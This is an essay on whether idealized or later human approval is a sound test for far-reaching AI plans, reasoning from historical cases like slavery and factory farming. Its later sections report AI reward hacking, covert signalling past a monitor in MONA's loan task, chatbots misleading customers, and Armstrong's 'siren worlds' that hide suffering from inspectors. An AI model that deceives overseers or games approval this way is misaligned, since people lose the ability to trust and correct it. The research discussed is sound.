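A Virginia planter in 1800 owns forty people. The first step in improving his judgment is to give him correct information and nothing else. He believes that Black people can't govern themselves, that freed slaves would murder their former owners, and that abolition would ruin the South. But the killings he has read about in Saint-Domingue came from a revolt against slavery. Britain freed some 800,000 people in its colonies in the 1830s without the massacres planters had predicted, and the American South grew more cotton without slaves in 1880 than it had with them in 1860.

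A slaveholding planter who was told that Black people were his intellectual equals might not believe it. In 1791 Benjamin Banneker, a free Black astronomer in Maryland, sent Thomas Jefferson an almanac he had calculated, with a letter against slavery. Jefferson replied politely, but in 1809 he told a friend that the letter showed a mind "of very common stature". A planter in Jefferson's position has strong motives for explaining such evidence away, and if we imagine him accepting it, we have changed more than his information. Some accurate information would also give him reasons to oppose abolition. Sugar production in Jamaica fell by about half in the decade after emancipation, and abolition would cost him most of his fortune.

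The second improvement is Lewis's vivid acquaintance. The planter has lived among enslaved people all his life, so he already has acquaintance in the ordinary sense. That kind of acquaintance can do little to change a person's views, as the case of the English clergyman John Newton shows. A trader on the African coast once held him in something close to slavery, yet he later converted to Christianity and then commanded slave ships for several years. He published his attack on the trade in 1788, more than thirty years after he stopped sailing.

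The planter lacks an accurate sense of what it is like to be a woman whose children he sells. Giving him that sense seems the most likely of the four improvements to move him, and he would still be recognisably himself afterwards. But a fair procedure would also have to show him his own family's ruin just as vividly, and the quiet evenings as well as the auctions, because the choice of scenes could largely determine his conclusion.

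The third improvement is consistency. The planter toasts the natural liberty of all men on the Fourth of July while keeping forty people enslaved. Some owners noticed this conflict and freed people. After Virginia made freeing people easier in 1782, its free Black population grew from perhaps 2,000 to about 20,000 by 1800, and Robert Carter, one of the richest planters, arranged for the gradual release of about 500 people. Nearly 350,000 remained enslaved. A planter could also become consistent by giving up his belief in natural liberty. In the 1850s the Virginia writer George Fitzhugh rejected the Declaration of Independence's claim that all men are equal and argued that slavery was a good arrangement for labourers of any race, a monstrous position but a more consistent one than Jefferson's.

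Yudkowsky would ask what kind of person the planter wishes he were. If the planter wishes he were less greedy, the extrapolation can remove his greed, as it removed Fred's hatred. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this move. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), he points out that a wish not to have a desire is itself just another desire, and asks why it should always take priority. Many planters also wished they were stricter masters, and an extrapolation that followed their ideals would have made them worse.

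The fourth improvement is to have him live among abolitionists, which makes it very hard to tell learning from replacement. Quakers tried something like it. From the 1750s John Woolman and other Quaker preachers visited slaveholding members of their church at home and reasoned with them, and in 1776 the Quakers of Philadelphia began expelling those who would not free their slaves. Many owners freed them, some presumably because they had been persuaded and others because they couldn't bear to lose their friends.

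### Whether he would change back

Scott Alexander took this worry further in his 2014 Slate Star Codex post *Don't Be An Asch-Hole*, imagining a white Southerner from the early 1800s who spends a few years in the present among people who all think slavery is wrong. Alexander suspected that the man would learn few new facts, since even proof that a Black person could be brilliant had changed few minds at the time, but he couldn't imagine the man supporting slavery for long. He wondered whether the man would conform to his neighbours again after returning home, or would see arguments he had missed before and be a little wiser than they were.

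The post's title refers to Solomon Asch, an American psychologist who in the 1950s asked people in a room full of actors to compare the lengths of lines. When the actors all gave the same plainly wrong answer, the participants went along with it about a third of the time. They did so much less often if they could write their answers down privately. Sending the Southerner home would distinguish between the two explanations in a similar way, because an opinion he holds only to fit in should fade once he is among different people.

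The test isn't perfect, since a man might return with a sound understanding and drop it out of fear, or keep for life an opinion he had only picked up from the people around him. But it does give the question "informed or replaced?" an answer that someone could in principle observe. Conversion through long residence usually doesn't, because converts rarely go back.

Alexander also suggested that a clever Southerner could get the benefit without travelling, by imagining a world that was certain slavery was terrible and asking himself how he would defend it there. Alexander tried this with his own opinions, and felt that he would still argue with a world that universally condemned abortion. One of his readers had supported abortion rights, but changed his mind when he pictured explaining them to a society that was horrified by them. Since their answers differed, the exercise probably brings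 out doubts that a person already has and can't by itself tell them whether the doubts are right.

Another way to separate the two is to look at the teacher. Carlsmith discusses *The Abolition of Man*, a 1943 book by the writer C. S. Lewis (no relation to the philosopher), which compares two ways of passing on values. Grown birds teach young birds to fly, while a poultry-keeper shapes birds for purposes they know nothing about. A Roman father who tells his son that it is noble to die for one's country is like the grown bird if he believes it, and like the poultry-keeper if he only finds it useful for sons to believe it. By this standard the Quakers were teaching the planters, since they believed what they said. But the sincere Roman father was passing on much the same idea of glory that the Greeks would have programmed into their machine. A teacher's sincerity shows that he isn't manipulating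 his pupil, but the pupil may still learn something false.

### Too much information for one mind

Railton and others want the adviser to be fully informed, and the most familiar objection is that nobody could be. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, and Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, both argue against the idea that a person with enough information at one time could judge their options well. The relevant information includes what each life would be like from the inside, and some experiences exclude others. In Sobel's example, someone who has experienced many possible first kisses can no longer experience another one as a person who has never been kissed.

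One could imagine wiping the person's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end, but there is little reason to trust the judgment of someone who suddenly remembers a thousand lives. Rosati adds that what people can appreciate depends on their character. A timid person would have to become bold to know what a bold life is like for the bold, and by then it isn't clear that she would still speak for her timid self.

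Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's diagnosis that the limits this procedure removes are part of what lets people value things as they do. Murphy compares it with a complaint about John Rawls's theory of justice, which relies on what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were. Critics said that such people are too abstract to choose anything, and that a contract between imaginary people doesn't bind real ones.

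A person's better-informed self might also be a bad adviser because it could see his actual life the way a healthy adult sees life with severe brain damage, and decide that he would be better off dead. A reader of Arbital's article proposes to prevent this by giving the adviser only the knowledge and skills that the person could have gained with enough time and resources. The adviser would then see him as misinformed and know how to correct his mistakes.

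Limits of this kind answer much of the objection. The planter doesn't need to have lived every possible life to judge slavery, only to compare it accurately with one or two alternatives. The objection is much more damaging to the larger question of whether he would endorse the present world as a whole. To answer that, he would have to know what life is like now for a nurse in Lyon and a garment worker in Dhaka, compare their lives with those of a monk and a ploughman in 1800, and weigh them all together. Even if we are confident about how an idealized person would judge a single reform, we shouldn't be as confident about his verdict on the whole world.

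### Enoch's question and Sobel's answer

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked why these theories correct people's desires at all, a more basic question that Sobel took up in his 2009 article. If someone wants to know the time, it makes sense to replace a flat battery in their watch, because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a flat battery wouldn't matter. Enoch argued that, likewise, correcting desires makes sense only if they are meant to track something independent of them. People who think that desires themselves make things good should therefore be content with the desires people actually have. He suspected that they correct desires because uncorrected ones lead to conclusions nobody can accept.

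Sobel replies that there is an independent fact to get right, but it is only what an option would be like. To find out which ice cream someone likes best, a tester can give them water between samples, change the order and hide the labels, without assuming that one flavour is correct. Someone who wants a thing because he has a false picture of it doesn't, in a sense, want that thing as it really is. Sobel also reports that Enoch exempted philosophers who openly offer their theory as a revision of how we think about value, and that several leading defenders had done so.

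The reply is convincing, but it justifies only some of the changes made to the planter. Accuracy is a reason to correct his facts and show him what enslavement is like, but not to make him consistent or less greedy, or to move him to Philadelphia. The last three changes need a different defence. The obvious one is that they would improve his moral judgment, but this assumes the kind of independent standard that Enoch said idealizers were relying on.

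Each further improvement to the planter makes it more certain that he would approve of abolition, but less clear that the approval would be his own. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it appealing to think that what is good for a person depends on something in that person, and asks why people should care about their own good if it need have nothing to do with their motivations. Robert Noggle similarly argues in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* that the standards for judging a life must not be completely alien to the person living it.

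### Results that depend on the path

Carlsmith's main concern is that the result may depend on details of the procedure that nobody has a principled way to choose. A novel could, for example, make no false claims and still regularly turn altruists into egoists. An altruist might be sure that reading it would make him an egoist, yet not know whether it would enlighten or corrupt him. The order of reading also matters. A planter who reads Fitzhugh first might dismiss every later slave narrative as sentimental propaganda, while one who starts with the narratives might give up on Fitzhugh partway through.

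Under one proposed test, a form of persuasion is suspect if it would have worked equally well for any conclusion. The fourth improvement looks bad by that test, since years among people who all agreed would probably have pulled him towards many other opinions if the group had held those instead. But people come to love their home towns and families in the same way, and few of them would call that brainwashing.

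Carlsmith also sees trouble with letting the person himself choose the procedure. The planter would probably choose to read his Bible and consult respectable neighbours, and would never choose to live with Quakers. If we ask which procedure he would choose once idealized, we must already know how to idealize him, like a group trying to choose the best voting system by voting with the best system. And if there is no moral truth apart from what people value, nothing outside the planter can settle which procedure is right either.

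The usual reply is to hope that nearly every reasonable procedure leads planters to condemn slavery, so that the choice of procedure doesn't matter. Carlsmith allows that there may be a good deal of agreement of this kind, but not that it would settle everything. He concludes that people can't spend their lives trying to approximate some ideal self, and have to decide for themselves whom to become and which imagined advisers to trust. This advice is reasonable for people alive today, but a planter of 1800 can no longer make those decisions, so anyone who reports his idealized verdict has made some of them for him.

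### Whether they would agree with us

Arbital compares idealization with the scientific method. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of an electron can still agree on how to measure it, and they can expect to get the same answer because the electron has a mass whatever they think. If morality is like that, a planter of 1800 and a schoolteacher of 2026 who both reflected well enough would reach the same moral views, but there is no particular reason to think these would be the views the teacher started with. If morality isn't like that, people who start with different values may well end up with different ones. Either way, it doesn't follow that better-informed people of the past would have come to hold present-day opinions.

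Yudkowsky didn't expect better-informed people of the past to approve of the present world. He wanted the extrapolation of human values to reveal practices that seem normal now but that people will one day see as crimes, as they came to see slavery. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

The treatment of animals is the most plausible candidate. People now kill more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and a great many live in crowded sheds. A visitor from 1800, used to bear-baiting and cockfights, might not mind at first, and he would probably be amazed that ordinary families eat meat every day. But suppose he goes through the planter's first three improvements. He learns what biologists know about pain in birds and pigs, gets a vivid sense of a broiler shed, and consistently applies his existing belief that pointless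 cruelty is wrong. These steps seem to lead him to condemn the present at least as easily as they led the planter to condemn slavery.

A few people came to oppose slavery and cruelty to animals without the benefit of later knowledge. Benjamin Lay, an English Quaker, kept a shop in Barbados, where he saw sugar slavery up close, and later moved to Pennsylvania. He attacked slaveholders for the rest of his life, in a book that Benjamin Franklin printed and in furious performances at Quaker meetings. He also refused to eat meat or wear leather. In 1789 Jeremy Bentham compared the two causes in a footnote and hoped that the law would one day protect animals as it had begun to protect slaves. The question, he wrote, is "Can they suffer?" He objected to making animals suffer but not to killing them quickly for food, so he would probably accept modern butchers but condemn most modern farms.

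Lay and Bentham were exceptional, since other clever men of the 18th century cared nothing for animals. But they show that people could reason in much the same way from the values of their time to both abolition and concern for animals. Anyone who thinks an idealized planter would give up his slaves, but an idealized visitor would accept our farms, needs to explain why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to farms. Alexander saw this difficulty in his own case, and thought that in a world where nobody ate meat or had ever tried to justify factory farming, he could say little in his own defense.

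Arbital excludes animals from the group whose wishes are extrapolated, partly because including them would settle in advance a moral judgment that people might later reject. If the extrapolated people care about animals, they can protect them. A fairly small minority who cared strongly might be enough, since most people would gain little from hurting animals in a world of plenty.

The idealized people might also be worse than present-day people. Arbital considers the possibility that nine in ten people are fundamentally selfish and, however well informed, would happily allow artificial minds to be enslaved as long as they were among the owners. A planter of that sort would still keep his forty slaves after every improvement. Arbital's fallback is to run the extrapolation again without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else if they had the power to. That might work, but it would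 select for concern about others rather than show that reflection produces it, just as Railton built equal concern into his account of morality.

The strength of the case for agreement therefore varies by subject. It is strongest for slavery, because its defenders relied on many false claims about people and the enslaved already thought it wrong. It is fairly strong for votes for women, because so many of the objections were predictions that proved false. On religion, almost everything depends on a question that the people making the estimates disagree about.

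Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda members who are cautious enough to fear ruining the future by programming an AI with their own mistakes. He thinks they might agree to extrapolate the wishes of everyone in the world, and would ask only that the extrapolation go far enough, because they would be sure that with enough knowledge everybody would see the truth of Islam. An atheist might accept the same arrangement just as calmly, expecting the opposite result.

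The priest from Burgundy would not object to fuller information either. Whether God exists is a question of fact, and a fully informed judge would know the answer. If the priest is right, the people of Dijon would change their minds and return to Mass.

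## What the comparison shows about approving superhuman plans

People asked to approve a superhuman plan would resemble the visitor from the past. They too would depend on a better-informed source, and the plan might change the values they used to judge it. Someone who accepts the repugnance argument might conclude that they shouldn't take their own revulsion at the plan very seriously. But a planned world would come about very differently from the present one, and most of the differences make approval riskier.

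### Worlds chosen because people would approve of them

Nobody steered the last two centuries towards a result that a priest from 1780 would like. Engineers laid water pipes because townspeople wanted water, so if the priest likes the pipes, that is some evidence that they are good by his standards. A planner that needs people's approval may instead search a huge number of possible futures for the ones they will rate most highly, and the futures it finds may be good or may only get high ratings.

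Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, explained the danger in 2014 with the example of a superintelligent AI that secretly means people harm. Its builders allow it only to present future worlds for inspection, along with steps that would really lead to them. If people approve a world, the steps bring it about. But the AI chooses which worlds to present, so it designs what Armstrong calls a siren world, which is irresistible to anyone who inspects it and hides terrible suffering where no inspector will look. It can do this because a whole future is far more complicated than any set of checks people could run on it.

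Armstrong imagines how such a world might win him over. At first it looks complicated, wrong and scary, but it hints at something more. As he looks deeper, he seems to understand his own values better, and each doubt he raises becomes another reason to admire it. Someone who had learned from history that good futures look repugnant at first would be especially easy to mislead this way, because they would take their initial fear as a promising sign.

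The argument holds without a hostile AI, because any search through every possible world will find siren worlds if they are possible, whoever runs the search. Armstrong also worries about *marketing worlds*, which contain no hidden evil but in which everything serves to impress the inspector. These may outscore good worlds, even though it seems easier to make people happy than to fake it. Armstrong compares a ruler whose people are happy and do as they please with a ruler of puppets that can display any feeling on command. An outsider who scores both populations will probably prefer the puppets, because happy people don't go around announcing that they are happy.

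Even a fair collection of past cases could show only a limited amount about how far to trust people's reactions to a plan. If a planner selects futures for their appeal, the bad ones it proposes will rarely repel anyone, so people's approval will be weak evidence that a plan is good, however reliable their reactions used to be.

A hypothetical example shows why the size of the search matters. Suppose that one possible plan in a thousand is good and passes inspection, one in a million is harmful but looks better to inspectors than any good plan, and all the others fail. A planner that examines 1,000 plans will probably find a good one, and has only a 0.1 percent chance of finding a harmful one that passes. A planner that examines ten million will find about ten harmful ones that pass, and if it proposes the plan that scores highest, that plan will be harmful. If it instead chose at random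 among all the plans that passed, including about 10,000 good ones, the chance of picking a harmful one would again be about 0.1 percent.

Armstrong recommends this kind of restraint. The planner could take the first acceptable world it finds, or people could limit it to realistic options. For example, 25 yes-or-no decisions about the future give only about 33 million possible worlds. That is probably too few to include a marketing world, as long as none of the options puts an approval-seeking AI in charge. One reader objected, correctly, that settling for an adequate score on what people check doesn't make a world any better in the respects they don't check. Restraint therefore protects people from the worst plans but does little to find the best ones. Past generations were similarly restrained, because they could only choose among a few changes close to what they already had.

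In open agency designs, independent models criticise each plan before people see it. This would help, but Armstrong sees an automated check as one more thing the winning plan has to get past.

Selection can mislead people even if nobody intends to deceive them. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses AI systems that improve themselves by trying several changes, scoring each on a test and keeping the best if it seems to beat the current version. In one case, every change makes the system slightly worse, but the test is noisy, so the system adopts some changes that score higher by luck. If each adopted change lowers true performance by 0.2 points and the system adopts one in half of all rounds, it will lose ten points over a hundred rounds while reporting about fifty improvements. It adopts harmful changes more often when it tries more changes per round. The result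 assumes a fresh test in every round, but developers usually reuse the same test, and the current version's lucky score may then make it harder to replace. People who judge plans by their descriptions are also a noisy test, and a planner could try far more plans on a simulation of these people than they could read.

### Whether later people could go back

Millions of people made the changes since 1800, often while opposing one another, and later generations undid some of them, as Americans did with Prohibition. A superhuman plan might prevent such reversals. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular person. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same values for millions of years, and plausibly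 for trillions.

They first explain why no government has lasted that long. Foreign enemies destroyed Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after twelve years. Leaders grow old and die, and their successors think differently. New technology favours new values. Farming, for example, probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy. Soldiers and officials sometimes turn against the rulers they serve.

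An institution that relied on AGI could avoid many of the things that end or change institutions. If it governed the whole world, it would have no foreign enemies. Its machines would not grow old, and copies in many places would survive any local disaster. A new invention would be unlikely to help a weak rival defeat an already dominant power. The institution would not need human soldiers, who might mutiny. To keep its values from shifting, it could store entire minds without errors and start a fresh copy for each difficult question, before that copy had a chance to change its mind.

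Such an institution might have preserved slavery in Saint-Domingue. Napoleon sent an army there in 1802, and his government restored slavery in other French colonies. Yellow fever killed most of the soldiers, some of the Polish troops changed sides, and the colony became independent as Haiti in 1804. An army of machines would not have caught fever or deserted, and the planters' stored minds could still be advising the government today.

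Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that such stability is feasible, not that it is likely. They assume that people first learn to make AI systems reliably pursue chosen goals, and they are less sure that nothing would cause those goals to drift. They also think some stability may be good. An institution could resist all change except through processes that people endorse in advance, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, and some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in something worse.

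One definition of lock-in is a sharp fall in uncertainty about how an important feature of the long-run future will turn out. A society that has thought for centuries and is very unlikely to change its mind meets this definition, even if it is free to do so. The difference between such a society and one that cannot change course matters to anyone who has to approve a plan, because the main danger is that later people will be unable to revise it. Approvers could insist on a way to reverse the plan without understanding the rest of it, though they might have to trust the planner that the reversal would work.

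Some past changes were irreversible too. Nobody can undo the European conquest of the Americas or bring back the languages that died out because of it. But people on other continents went on living in other ways, so a mistake in one place did not determine everyone's future.

### One history, told by the people it produced

People know how large changes turn out from only one history. They may approve of the changes that shaped them, and they cannot see how differently things might have gone.

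In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. If he and others had judged differently at such moments, there might now be few people left to call the fears of 1945 exaggerated. A visitor from 1800 who recoiled from nuclear weapons might therefore have been right about the risk, even though no nuclear war has happened since 1945. A list of past fears that came to nothing makes taking risks look safer than it was, because people can compile such a list only if they survived those risks.

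A plan that changed the whole world at once would make this problem worse. If it went badly, there might be nobody left to record the mistake, or everyone left might approve of the result because the plan had changed their values.

### Outcomes that people may lack the concepts for

The visitor is human, and people can learn each other's concepts. A boy from 1780 who grew up in present-day Dijon could become an electrician, and the priest could learn how vaccines work in an afternoon if he trusted his teacher. But there is no evidence that people could understand every superhuman plan, however much they were taught.

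In his chapter *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer writes seven short memoirs by imaginary humans whose purpose is to do what ants want. In one, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters with spears, but they never study disease, so they can do nothing when the colonies start dying. In another, they are free to act as they like and take great satisfaction in killing anteaters, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms, release them beside the colonies and kill them there. The ants could neither have predicted this nor understood an explanation.

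In further memoirs, the humans face restrictions like those in real proposals for safe AI. Humans who may only give the ants information can tell them where food is, but can't explain a fungus. Humans who may only do things that ants would recognise can lead an infected ant away from the colony, but can't make an antifungal drug. When the humans may do anything that leaves the anthill as it is, they spread through the galaxy to protect the ants, while the ants stay on Earth without knowing what a planet is.

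In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light to watch other colonies develop quickly. This is an extreme case of idealized endorsement. Conitzer doubts that the Council's question has an answer, because the ants would have to become different creatures to understand the options.

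He also considers that AI might surpass people by less than this, so that with a lot of effort and help they could still contribute usefully to decisions, but he isn't convinced. Humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence, and a century after physicists developed quantum theory, people still have little intuitive grasp of it. The visitor from the past belongs to this milder case, so we can learn something from their reactions about plans that people could understand with years of teaching, but very little about plans they could never understand.

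The analogy may exaggerate the difficulty. Unlike ants, people can demand a way to stop what is happening. They also accept treatments they don't understand, such as anaesthetics, because they can recognise the results that matter to them. They could judge a plan the same way, by whether it would leave them alive, free and able to change course. Conitzer allows that people might settle for limits that close off many of the universe's opportunities, as long as they admit what they are giving up.

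Conitzer thinks much depends on whether there are moral facts. If there are, a superintelligent AI is more likely than people to discover them, and people might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. But he asks whether they would still accept its conclusion if the right thing turned out to be for humanity to die out gradually and a society of lizards to fill the universe.

### Hanson and Carlsmith on successors

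Hanson thinks people's descendants were never going to share their values, even without AI. He argues that human cultures are very flexible and that, over the past 100,000 years, they have changed at rates that roughly follow technology and the economy. He argues that these rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, so people alive today may live to see descendants who have alien values and may be more powerful than they are. He asks whether it matters so much that AI successors would come from metal and mathematics instead of parents.

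In Carlsmith's account, Hanson also expects AI systems to be fairly similar to people, because they will develop to fit human jobs and the law will constrain them. Carlsmith thinks this conclusion is too quick, since a system can do a job well without sharing its employer's values, and laws may not protect people from AI systems that hold most of the hard power. One reader defended Hanson by arguing that AI systems might not unite against people, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else. In that case, many agents would still shape the future. Another reader answered that this assumes many of the systems are reliably aligned with people.

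Hanson also argues from the past that since people today are glad the ancient Greeks didn't manage to make later generations more Greek, perhaps they should not try to control their own successors. Carlsmith replies that almost everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values. If people carelessly created beings that wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would be glad that nobody had interfered. For people deciding whether to interfere, the better question is whether the Greeks themselves, on reflection, would be glad that they had not interfered. On a traditional answer that Carlsmith describes, Aristotle could come to see that slavery was wrong, so preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards.

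Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he denies that reason had much to do with how values changed. He seems to hold both that the Greeks would be horrified by the present even after reflection and that people today should follow their example. Carlsmith says this sounds like a recipe for a future that would horrify us even if we fully understood it.

Carlsmith's test is the right one for people deciding whether to approve a plan, because they need to know what they have reason to do. But it tests idealized endorsement, so its results depend on what reflection includes. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson may overestimate how horrified the Greeks would be on reflection. He remains uneasy about shaping later people's values, though he doesn't consider it brainwashing to influence which people come to exist.

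Hanson's argument still has some force against a committee that rejects every plan. Rejecting a plan doesn't preserve the present, because values will keep changing anyway, possibly faster than before. The committee should therefore compare the plan with the likely course of events without it.

### Four approval rules for a committee of 1800

How much these difficulties matter depends on the rule for approval. Suppose that in 1800 a committee of British landowners, bishops, officials and merchants has to decide on five changes: smallpox vaccination, the abolition of slavery, votes for women, nuclear weapons and factory farming. They receive an honest description of each change, a few pages long. We can compare which changes would pass under four approval rules.

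Under immediate endorsement, the committee votes on first hearing. It would probably accept vaccination, which the English doctor Edward Jenner had described in print in 1798. Parliament awarded him £10,000 for it in 1802. The committee would reject abolishing slavery, since in 1796 the House of Commons had voted down a bill to end even the slave trade, by four votes. It would certainly reject votes for women. The politician Charles James Fox, who wanted to extend the vote to more men, told the Commons in 1797 that not even the most absurd theorists had suggested giving it to women.

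The House of Commons of 1800 would have welcomed factory farming. The harvests of 1799 and 1800 were poor and people were rioting over the price of bread, so cheap meat for every family would have sounded wonderful. Few members would have objected on behalf of the animals, since in April 1800 the House rejected a ban on bull-baiting by two votes.

Reactions to nuclear weapons are the hardest to predict. Britain was at war with France, and a bomb that could destroy Paris would have tempted some members and appalled others. In a similar case in 1812, the naval officer Thomas Cochrane proposed attacking French ports with the fumes of burning sulphur. The experts who examined the plan thought it might work, but the government shelved it, partly because enemies might copy it. Another committee rejected the plan in 1846 because it was not civilised warfare, and both objections still seem good.

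Under **idealized endorsement**, someone estimates how the committee would vote after informed reflection. Its members would still accept vaccination. Like the Virginia planter, they would probably accept abolition. They would probably also accept votes for women, but they might well reject factory farming. More information might not settle the question of nuclear weapons, because informed and thoughtful people still disagree about whether deterrence has prevented more deaths than it risks.

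Under **later endorsement**, a change goes ahead and the people who live with it decide whether to keep it. All five changes would go ahead. The British have kept vaccination, abolition and votes for women. Factory farming would survive too, since most people buy its products, and in 2022 about 63 percent of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban it. South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons, but nine countries have them now, and nobody can erase the knowledge of how to build them.

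**No veto.** Nobody has to approve, and whatever someone proposes goes ahead, including the state breeding that Haldane expected people to get used to.

| Change | Immediate endorsement | Idealized endorsement | Later endorsement | No veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Accepts | Accepts | Tries and keeps | Goes ahead |
| Abolition of slavery | Blocks | Probably accepts | Tries and keeps | Goes ahead |
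| Votes for women | Blocks | Probably accepts | Tries and keeps | Goes ahead |
| Nuclear weapons | Unclear | Unclear | Tries, and can't fully undo | Goes ahead |
| Factory farming | Accepts | Probably blocks | Tries and keeps | Goes ahead |

Requiring immediate endorsement would block two changes that nearly everyone now values and allow one that the idealized committee would probably reject. Lists of past mistakes usually leave out mistaken approvals, although a planner searching for plans that people will like is more likely to cause them than mistaken rejections.

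Idealized endorsement seems to do best, but the entries in that column don't come from people living in 1800, so their agreement with thoughtful opinion in 2026 shows very little. The other columns are based at least partly on recorded votes.

Requiring later endorsement would have let all five changes begin, just as having no veto would. The two rules differ only when people can reverse a change and those it harms have a say. Nuclear weapons fail the first condition because nobody could withdraw them completely. People could stop factory farming within a few years, but the animals it harms can't vote.

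The result also depends on who sits on the committee. Nearly nine in ten people in Saint-Domingue before the revolution were enslaved, so a committee drawn by lot from that colony would have approved abolition immediately. Much of the apparent failure of immediate endorsement therefore came from not asking the people most affected.

A mixed rule would have done better than any of the four. The committee could have allowed reversible changes on a small scale and required advance approval for irreversible ones. Vermont had banned adult slavery in its 1777 constitution, so members could have looked at the results before deciding for the colonies. Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, when it was a small territory that could have repealed the law. Nuclear weapons would have needed advance approval. But the mixed rule would still have let factory farming through, and it assumes people can tell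 beforehand which changes are reversible. It also relies on the five changes coming up separately, and a planner could package vaccination with something the committee should refuse.

### Approval rules in AI training

Researchers who train AI systems must also choose when people should give their approval. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. In *reward hacking*, it earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted.

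In January 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a method that relies on approval given in advance. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

reward now + expected reward from all later steps,

so a system can learn a long strategy that nobody understands, as long as it pays off in the end. Under their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, the system maximises

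reward now + the overseer's approval of this step,

where the approval is the overseer's own judgment of how useful the step will be later. The system gains nothing from a plan whose early steps don't make sense to the overseer.

Researchers tested the method, MONA, on tasks that invite reward hacking. In one, a language model first wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and its reward depended on whether the program passed those tests. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. With MONA, it earned a lower measured reward but wrote better programs.

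In another task, a model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summary alone. Training rewarded decisions based on nationality, but a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to signal nationality covertly through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant's loan as small compared with her income, but when the researchers changed only her nationality to English, it described her as having an "extremely low margin". The model trained with MONA did not do this.

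When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on results, the cheating returned. They had a frozen model finish the loan task and used its score as the approval. The model in training soon learned to hint at nationality in a way that influenced the frozen model. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. In their ranking of approval methods by safety, the overseer's own predictions come near the top, followed by a prediction market or a team of researchers, then simulated results. Approval based on real results comes last and amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

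An AI planner trained this way for the committee of 1800 would have learned to propose vaccination and factory farming, and would have had no reason to propose abolition. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method, MONA, can keep an AI from learning good plans that its overseers don't recognize as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, which experts at first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made that move difficult or impossible to learn. They don't recommend the method for present systems, because they think the dangers are still limited.

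The method also does nothing about a single step that deceives the overseer. A trained system still has an incentive to make people think an action will turn out well. A siren world described in full in a single proposal would therefore get past the method unless the overseer had some other way to detect the deception.

Also in January 2025, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argued for asking people for feedback later. They trained chatbots to advise shoppers. The chatbots learned to mislead when their reward depended on how satisfied the customer was at the end of the conversation. One claimed that two products had the 8K screen a customer needed, when none of the products did. Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, uses a language model to simulate what happens after the customer decides, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing the simulation.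 In training, another language model played the customer.

They then had 200 people use one chatbot or the other:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated results |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
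| Regret rate | 64 percent | 23 percent |

The first row is the most relevant to approving plans. People rated the two chatbots almost the same when they had only the conversation to judge by, although one had served them far worse.

Farquhar and colleagues object that hindsight lets a system cheat over several steps, as they found in the loan task. Liang and colleagues studied misleading answers within a single consultation, which MONA doesn't address, so both results can be right. They defend simulation on the grounds that its errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the customer, so the chatbot gains nothing by distorting them. That is harder to guarantee if the system seeking approval can also influence the simulator, and harder still if people have to judge a simulated century. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that long, multi-stage processes will need a better method than their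 current one.

The mathematics also keeps the customer's preferences fixed. The simulation shows whether the television has the right screen, and the customer judges it by the same standards as before. Simulated results would correct the 1800 committee's mistaken predictions about votes for women, but not a bishop's religious objections. Feedback after simulated results is therefore closer to a form of idealized endorsement in which only people's information improves than to later endorsement by people whose values have changed.

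An earlier project, *ProgressGym*, tried to train AI systems to follow changing values. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that systems trained only on present opinion would reinforce it and lock it in. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and used it to further train modern language models, one pair for each of nine centuries. They described each model's values by its answers to thousands of questions about moral choices and worldviews. An AI system then learned from one century's model after another, and was scored on how closely its values matched those of the century it had reached or, in a harder task, those of later centuries.

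By this measure, progress means closeness to whatever people believed later. If people in the 19th century had grown more approving of slavery, a system that anticipated this would have scored well. Qiu and colleagues present the measure as a way to avoid assuming a direction for moral progress, but it makes whatever people later endorsed correct by definition. The historical models were also modern models with extra training, so they already contained information about later events. Qiu and colleagues say that the models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, that the texts lack cultural diversity, and that the results are "merely exploratory".

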